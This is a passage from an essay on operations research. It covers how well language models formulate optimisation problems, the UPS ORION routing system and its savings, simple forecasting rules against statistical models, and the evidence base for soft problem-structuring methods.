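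The best model, Grok 4.6, met all the requirements in 88 per cent of its attempts. Its overall score, which counted failed attempts as zero, was 0.87, compared with 1 for the experts. When the models' plans met the requirements, they were about as good as the experts' plans. The comparison somewhat favours the experts, because their score comes from work that clients had accepted and so includes no failures.

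Coding was not the largest source of error for most of the AI models. Misunderstood objectives and mistakes about what is uncertain, or about who knows what and when, made up 69 per cent of Grok 4.6's errors. Missing or wrong fixed constraints made up 43 per cent of Claude Opus 5's errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that better programming alone would not correct such errors.

The models also asked at least 87 per cent of their questions before writing any solver code. Some models' later questions were more likely to resolve a specific difficulty, perhaps partly because a model that asks late has usually run into one. This pattern still fits Tomlinson's account of OR, in which people come to understand their situation during the study.

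### Deciding what the problem is

In these tests, a correct answer exists before the conversation starts. Ge and colleagues removed facts from complete problems, and the clients in Wang and colleagues' test had already accepted a solution. In their paper, She and colleagues try to recover the problem a user intends, and they distinguish this from problem structuring, which helps people develop a shared definition. *ParetoChat* (2026) similarly distinguishes clarifying a problem from finding out which trade-offs people want within it.

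In one of She and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.1 solved problems much more accurately when it had three flawed descriptions of the same problem than when it had one, because the descriptions could correct each other. But a head teacher who describes school lunch as a cost and parents who describe it as part of growing up are not giving flawed descriptions of the same problem. A language model that combined their accounts into one objective would be making a decision that they should make themselves.

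Conversation can still help each person work out what to ask for. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, studied school start times in San Francisco. An earlier attempt to optimise start times in Boston had failed because people felt left out. In San Francisco, researchers gave principals, parents and officials interactive tools to explore possible schedules.

Drossman and colleagues tested whether a language model could play a similar role in a smaller version of the problem, with ten schools and three start times, which allows 59,049 schedules. Other language models played the stakeholders, each with a hidden formula for scoring schedules. In nearly 3,500 conversations, the system found the stakeholder's best schedule 65 per cent of the time, compared with 17 per cent when it had only one exchange, even though the stakeholders talked about early mornings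 and worried families rather than weights and constraints.

This is good evidence that an assistant can discover one person's trade-offs, at least when that person's preferences are fixed. Real parents may change their minds when they see a schedule. If two principals each got their best schedule, the district would still have to choose between the two schedules.

In *The Irrational Decision*, the computer scientist Benjamin Recht reaches a similar conclusion about mathematical methods in general. According to Hedgecock's summary in *Messy people vs authoritarian systems*, Recht credits game theory with improving the allocation of school places, medical training posts and donated organs, but thinks it is valuable only alongside human judgement because priorities and values keep changing. Hedgecock adds that Recht says little in the book about who owns the data and the systems, which matters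 when the owner also sets the objective.

Some researchers want to use language models for problem structuring itself. Yearworth (2025), in *Machine learning processes relevant to the development of a Problem Structuring Platform*, proposes an online system that would sort large collections of documents to produce first drafts of causal maps. A language model would supply general knowledge about the situation. Sabbah and Li (2025), in *When humans and large language models collaborate, problem-finding illuminates*, study how the models can help people find problems when many parties are involved. These uses are harder to test than translation because there is no expert solution to compare with a group's definition of its own problem.

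A language model could merge the four interviews about school lunches into one map within minutes, saving an analyst a good deal of work. But it might treat "cheaper ingredients" and "duller food" as the same idea, and so remove the link between them that the cook had supplied. No solver would report this error, so the cook would have to notice it and feel able to say so in front of the chairman.

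## What the record of use shows

No description of a method can settle whether the cook would speak up in front of the chairman, because that depends on the people in the room. Evidence from real projects can help, but the kind of evidence differs between approaches. Companies report their own savings from optimisation, researchers have tested simple rules on past data, and the people who ran problem structuring projects have usually written the accounts of them.

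### Delivery routes at UPS

The delivery company UPS has one of the best-documented optimisation systems. *UPS Optimizes Delivery Routes* (Holland, Levis and colleagues, 2017) describes the system, ORION, which works out the order in which each of the company's 55,000 American drivers should make the day's stops. A typical driver has 140 to 160 stops, some with a promised time, and 140 stops can be made in about 10²⁴¹ different orders.

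UPS could write its routing problem as an integer program, but its tests showed that the program would take too long to solve. The full list of addresses is certain only when the van is loaded, and the driver leaves straight away. One wasted minute per driver per day would cost 15 million dollars a year. The company therefore built a heuristic, which searches for better routes mainly by altering the ones it has. The search is fast but does not guarantee the cheapest route.

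After months of following the first version's routes in a car, the team concluded that drivers could not use them. The routes followed no regular pattern from day to day and ignored how the van was loaded, so drivers would have had to hunt for packages. Some businesses would have received their deliveries late in the day, when drivers normally came to collect from them. The maps also put customers in the wrong places and gave wrong travel times. UPS gave the team 12 months to prove the idea or close the project.

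The team then argued about what was missing. Its OR specialists saw a travelling salesman problem with time limits, while its industrial engineers judged routes by the company's existing methods. They all wanted routes to be consistent from day to day but could not define consistency, and work stalled. They restarted it by spending months building routes by hand for one territory, and found that UPS, after about a century of deliveries, had few rules for what made a good route.

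Their solution drew on the "base route", a standard path through all the streets in an area that drivers already roughly followed. From past deliveries, the team worked out a usual range of positions for each customer, such as third to tenth. ORION then looks for the route with the lowest total of:

travel cost + waiting cost + penalties for lateness + penalties for serving customers outside their usual positions

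Suppose moving a customer from tenth to fourteenth would save 3 dollars of driving, but the penalty is 1 dollar for each place beyond the range. The penalties would total 4 dollars, so the customer stays tenth. The team also added penalties for left turns and for zigzagging across busy streets. UPS had arrived at two of Brown and Rosenthal's rules: to use penalties instead of rigid limits and to keep new plans close to old ones.

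Some managers at UPS believed the company could never get maps accurate enough for ORION, its routing software. UPS bought a commercial map database and corrected it with GPS positions recorded by drivers' handheld computers and vans. Preparing one route for ORION was initially expected to take 17 person-days, much of it spent on the map, but later took six. At six days each, 55,000 routes would take 330,000 person-days.

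UPS could optimise despite missing data because it could afford to create the data. The project cost 295 million dollars, or about 5,400 per driver. UPS expected to save 300 to 400 million a year, or 5,500 to 7,300 per driver, once all its drivers used the system. A courier firm with 50 drivers and the same saving per driver would gain only about 300,000 dollars a year, so it could not justify such a project on its own, although it might buy the software from another company.

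To persuade people, the team built a computer game in which managers tried to beat ORION's routes. Every driver took two simulated rides. Halfway through an early demonstration ride, a vice-president stopped and asked whether UPS had spent years telling its drivers to do the wrong thing. Some people remained unconvinced. Holland and colleagues admit that some drivers can do better than ORION, which misses things a person would easily notice. Transport Topics' *UPS Routing Program ORION Helps Drivers Trim Miles, Reduce Costs* reports that UPS still encourages drivers to use their own judgement at times.

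### How far to trust the savings

By December 2015 ORION had saved 320 million dollars, slightly more than it had cost, according to Holland and colleagues. The forecast for full use was based on driving 100 million fewer miles a year, or about 7.3 miles per driver per working day. One of the project's leaders told Transport Topics that saving a mile per driver per day is worth 50 million dollars a year. At that rate, 7.3 miles would be worth about 364 million. The figures are consistent, though all come from UPS.

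The savings have better support than most such figures, because a finance group with no stake in the project estimated and verified them. Their cause is less clear. UPS compared each delivery centre's performance before, during and after the introduction of ORION, but each centre had to update its work measurements and check its base routes before starting, and this may have saved money by itself.

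The timing of the measurements could also make the system look better than it was. The installation team left a centre only after it had shown the required improvement for at least two weeks. Results vary from week to week, so some centres will have passed by luck. However, centres continued to show gains in their second year and beyond, so luck is unlikely to explain most of the saving.

Selection is a larger problem, because successful projects are more likely to be written up. The paper was an entry for the Franz Edelman Award, a prize for achievement in operations research, and INFORMS (2016) describes the winning presentation, which included a video of employees praising the project. Suppose 200 companies start projects like this and half of them succeed. If 40 per cent of the successes and 4 per cent of the failures are published, readers will see 40 successes and four failures, an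 apparent success rate of 91 per cent. ORION came within a year of closing, and if it had closed, there would probably have been no paper. Its record is good evidence that optimisation can be worthwhile in a messy daily operation, but not of how often it is.

### Simple rules for customers and cars

Simple rules are easier to test fairly, because researchers can run a rule and a model on the same past data. A shop whose customers sign no contract never learns directly that one of them has left for good. Since the 1910s, mail-order companies have dropped anyone who has bought nothing for a fixed period, such as 12 months, a rule of thumb that researchers call the hiatus rule.

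In 2008 Wübben and von Wangenheim compared the rule with statistical models, using data from three retailers. One of the models, the Pareto/NBD, assumes that each customer buys at random moments, at a steady personal rate λ, until leaving for good. If customers leave at rate μ, the chance that someone who has bought nothing for a time s is still a customer is:

1 ÷ [1 + (μ/(λ + μ)) × (e^((λ + μ)s) − 1)]

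Suppose two people have bought nothing for six months, and the dropout rate μ is 0.05 a month. The one who used to buy about once a month has only a 4 per cent chance of still being a customer, while the one who used to buy about once a year has a 69 per cent chance. A nine-month rule classes both as active, so the model ought to have a clear advantage.

In practice the rule did at least as well as the models at separating active customers from inactive ones and at picking out the best future customers. The models did better only at forecasting the purchases of the whole customer base. One possible reason is that real customers do not buy at random times or leave permanently. *Need for market segmentation* (2014) reports that such models, applied to an online grocer's data, predicted that some customers would remain active for at least another thousand years.

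Artinger, Kozodi and colleagues (2018), in *Recency*, extended the comparison from three retailers to 60 data sets, including bank transfers, hospital admissions, droughts and sports results. They gave each method the first half of the records and had it predict which events would happen again in the second half. They scored each method by averaging its accuracy on events that recurred and its accuracy on events that did not. Under this scoring, a method that always predicts "no" gets 50 per cent, however rarely events recur.

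The hiatus rule had the highest average score, ahead of two customer models, logistic regression (a standard statistical method) and random forests (a machine-learning method that combines many decision trees). But it came first in only 60 per cent of the data sets. It did poorly at predicting the winner of the Eurovision Song Contest, because the date of a country's last win does little to predict its next.

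The rule did well where the time since the last event held most of the useful information, as it did in most of the data sets. The amount of data made no measurable difference, whereas dividing investments equally does well when records are few.

Two of the paper's four authors had reason to hope for this result, since Wangenheim had worked on the 2008 study and Gigerenzer is a leading advocate of simple rules. *A generalised comparison of Pareto/NBD based forecasts*, by other researchers, tested four tasks, including predicting when a customer would next buy, and found that the models beat the rules. *Ticking Away the Moments* has also improved the models by adding the regularity of each customer's purchases, which helps to show when a once-frequent buyer has stopped buying for good.

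None of these scores measures profit. If a catalogue costs 1 to send and brings in 50 from an active customer, it is worth sending to anyone with more than a 2 per cent chance of being active. Dropping an active customer is then a much worse mistake than writing to an inactive one, and a manager needs the probability that a customer is active more than a yes-or-no classification.

Artinger and Gigerenzer studied how dealers price used cars, a decision closer to Simon's account of satisficing. A dealer sets a target price for a car and lowers it if the car does not sell. The threshold falls as it did in the sale of the lathe, but a dealer sells many similar cars and can use each sale to set the next target.

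Price records can show that dealers behave this way, but they cannot show directly whether it earns more than calculated prices would. Each car sells once, so nobody sees what it would have fetched at another price. A researcher has to model the buyers to make the comparison, and the result depends on that model.

Wide use does not show that a rule is good. *Making customer relationship decisions* (Persson and Ryals, 2014) found that managers in leading Nordic banks often relied on rules of thumb rather than calculations of each customer's worth, even though their systems could supply the calculations. The managers may have known something that the systems left out, or they may have been losing money.

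### Reports of problem structuring

The main evidence for problem structuring is a collection of cases. Mingers and Rosenhead reviewed 51 reported applications in 2004. Elsewhere Mingers gives examples including a polluted river in Chennai, crowd safety at London's Notting Hill Carnival and the strategy of a newly privatised electricity company. These cases show that people facing very different problems have found the methods usable. They do not give a success rate, for the same reason that prize entries do not give one for optimisation.

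Each report is also weaker than the one on ORION. *Towards a new framework for evaluating systemic problem structuring methods* (Midgley, Cavana and colleagues, 2013) cites several reviews which found that most researchers justified their claims for participative methods by personal reflection alone. Most of the others interviewed participants afterwards. No independent finance group checked the results of the Salford children's services project, and it is hard to see what one would have counted.

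Connell's 2001 account is unusual because it describes an apparently unsuccessful project that used soft systems methodology. Failure can be hard to define in this work. If a group meets to plan a new computer system and then decides not to buy one, the project may have failed, or it may have prevented an expensive mistake. An advocate who would count this as a success should be able to say, before a project starts, what would count as a failure.

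Surveys avoid relying on published cases. Mingers and Taylor asked practitioners about soft systems methodology in 1992, and Ranyard, Fildes and Hu looked in 2015 at how problem structuring and the newer analytics movement had affected OR practice. Like the OR Society's Commission in the 1980s, such surveys depend on who replies. If 100 of 1,000 practitioners use a method, and half of the users but only a tenth of the others reply, the researchers will receive 50 replies from users and 90 from non-users. They will conclude that 36 per cent of practitioners use the method, when the true figure is 10 per cent.

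Other evidence suggests that the published record misses some use. Yearworth and White, in *The Non-Codified Use of Problem Structuring Methods*, argue that engineering organisations do a great deal of problem structuring without calling it that. They drew up a set of tests for recognising it and applied them to three cases. The tests need to be strict, because under a loose definition ordinary meetings would count as problem structuring.

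Senior managers may work differently. For *Understanding Decision Problem Structuring by Executives*, Dillon (2002) interviewed 16 heads of medium and large organisations in New Zealand. Their descriptions were closer to general accounts of how people decide than to any of the recommended methods. They regularly satisficed, and sometimes a solution came first and prompted the decision. These were the executives' own descriptions, from one region, and they do not show whether the decisions turned out well.

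### Why controlled comparison is hard

A trial that randomly assigned some organisations to use a method and the rest to hold ordinary meetings, then compared the results, would give stronger evidence than the record of use. Midgley and colleagues review the obstacles to such a trial. The outcome depends on the facilitator's skill, the local situation and what people want from the project, as well as on the method. Two situations are rarely similar enough to compare, and one researcher they cite considers it unethical to use a community with a real problem as a control group.

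The ethical objection is weaker than the practical ones. If nobody knows whether a method helps, a community that gets a well-run ordinary meeting instead loses no known benefit. Random assignment would even out differences in skill and circumstances, but only with enough projects. Suppose a method raises the chance of a good outcome from 50 to 70 per cent, a large effect. Researchers would need about 90 projects with the method and 90 without to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it by the usual statistical test. That total is more than three times the number of applications in Mingers and Rosenhead's review. UPS, by contrast, could observe thousands of routes, all with the same measures of success.

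Researchers have also run some laboratory experiments, which are easier to arrange. These experiments can answer technical questions, such as whether a group records more ideas with computers than with a flip chart. Midgley and colleagues doubt that they reveal much about conflict, because volunteers do not have to live with their decisions in the way that a school cook, who could lose a job, would.

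The largest comparison they cite is by Beierle and Cayford, who scored 239 cases of public participation on a standard set of variables. More intensive processes, such as mediation workshops, did better on a wide range of results than less intensive ones, such as public meetings. This is mildly encouraging for problem structuring, which is also intensive. But the study did not treat problem structuring as a separate category, and organisers may choose intensive processes when they already have money and willing participants.

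Midgley and colleagues propose to build up comparable evidence gradually. In their framework, evaluators consider the method, the context, the purposes of the people involved and the outcomes together. They have also worked on a questionnaire for participants to fill in after a workshop, so that each group learns something useful and researchers can later compare many groups. This is more practical than a large trial, but participants can report more reliably on whether they felt heard than on whether they made a better decision than they would have otherwise.

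### The American exception

In 2008 Mingers wrote that every country except the United States had accepted soft methods as an important part of OR. He gave a narrower account in *Soft OR Comes of Age* (2011), where he said that the methods had developed almost entirely in Britain and in countries with close academic ties to it, such as Canada, Australia and New Zealand, with little work under that name in the rest of Europe.

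America still stood out because it had the most operational researchers and the two leading journals, *Operations Research* and *Management Science*. By 2011 neither had published a paper based on soft OR methods, and one was explicitly limited to mathematical modelling. Yet an editorial in *Management Science* had introduced Rittel's idea of wicked problems to the field in 1967.

Mingers points to the way American universities made OR a mathematical subject as it became established there. The journals help to keep it mathematical. Publishing in them affects promotion and tenure, so a young academic who takes up soft methods takes a risk, and journals that receive few papers on these methods have few referees who know them. The name is also a disadvantage, since many people take "soft" to mean imprecise.

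American analysts have other ways of doing similar work, such as Keeney's decision analysis, so the absence of soft OR from the journals does not mean that they ignore disputed goals. In 2007 the president of INFORMS, the American professional society, urged members to take on messy strategic problems but did not mention soft OR.

The methods' absence from the journals is a poor guide to whether they work. Referees may have rejected them because the evidence was weak or because they were not mathematics, and outsiders could not tell which. The absence does mean that the strongest sceptics have had little reason to test the methods, and that their users have seldom had to convince a hostile referee.

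### Using hard and soft methods together

Mingers favours combining soft methods with mathematical models, and recommends using the models wherever they fit part of a situation without distorting it. ORION's team did something like this without using either label. They had to agree on what a good route was before they could write an objective for it. Building routes by hand gave the specialists and the engineers something to argue over.

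*Human-centric analytics* (Phillips, 2026) describes in detail a deliberate combination of approaches. Phillips spent four and a half years as an analyst at a manufacturer of biological drugs that wanted to smooth its production. Testing times varied widely, and customers caused sudden peaks in demand by buying up their preferred batches. Phillips tried many tools and reports both failures and successes.

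| Tool | Who shaped it | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ratio of expected to actual production time | The analyst, responding to a senior manager and planning staff | It became a regular part of daily meetings |
| Charts that separate real changes in demand from noise | The analyst and a senior manager | The planners never used the spreadsheets; one planner took up the mathematics three years later, with new software |
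| Displays of weekly data | The analyst and a manager | The manager found them useful, but they did not suit the planners' daily work |
| A new process for planning sales and production | The people who would use it | A task that had taken three days took 30 minutes |

Phillips concludes that tools succeed when their users help to design them. The table fits that conclusion, but the tools also differed in other ways. A ratio is easier to understand than a control chart, and the planning process came last, when the company had better data and software. In a smaller but more persuasive episode, the quality teams ignored displays that a production planner had built for them, then came to rely on very similar ones that she built with their help. The teams' involvement probably made the difference, although the planner had also had coaching in between.

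For its largest combined project, the company used soft systems workshops to design a simulation of the factory. Agreeing on what the simulation should contain was the slowest part, and it exposed gaps in the data. Senior managers found the finished model hard to follow because they had not helped to build it, so the team cut it down to a version they could absorb in 15 minutes. Nobody used the model after that, but staff kept using many of the smaller analyses made along the way and changed how they responded to sudden demand. Tomlinson had seen the same effect among managers at the Coal Board.

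Another project stopped because people could not agree on what "demand" meant. The analyst wanted to trace how swings in demand grew as they passed along the supply chain. The planners used the word for sales orders, while a support team in America used it for the transactions passed between two computer systems each night. The analyst used a third definition. Even if each group had supplied accurate figures, a model that mixed them would have been wrong. The senior manager saw no immediate use for the work, and Phillips dropped it.

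The study is limited because it covers only one company and Phillips helped to create the events it describes. The systematic record began about two years in, so she interpreted the earlier events afterwards. She reports substantial savings in stock but gives no figure for them. The tools were forecasts, statistics and simulations, so the study is better evidence about mathematical methods in general than about optimisation.

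Phillips connects the findings with other recent work. Zhang and colleagues argued in 2025 that companies make social and strategic choices, as well as technical ones, when they design software to manage people. In 2026 Katsikopoulos and Gigerenzer showed how to turn managers' intuition into simple, explicit rules. Both treat the knowledge of the people doing the job as something to build into a system from the start.

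Phillips also applied the approach to a project that used AI to study misinformation during the COVID-19 pandemic. Patient groups became well engaged, helping to label the data and discussing the results in workshops. The people responsible for public health messages, whom the project was meant to help, resisted it most. Phillips puts this down largely to the team bringing them in late and choosing AI as the solution before asking them what the problem was.
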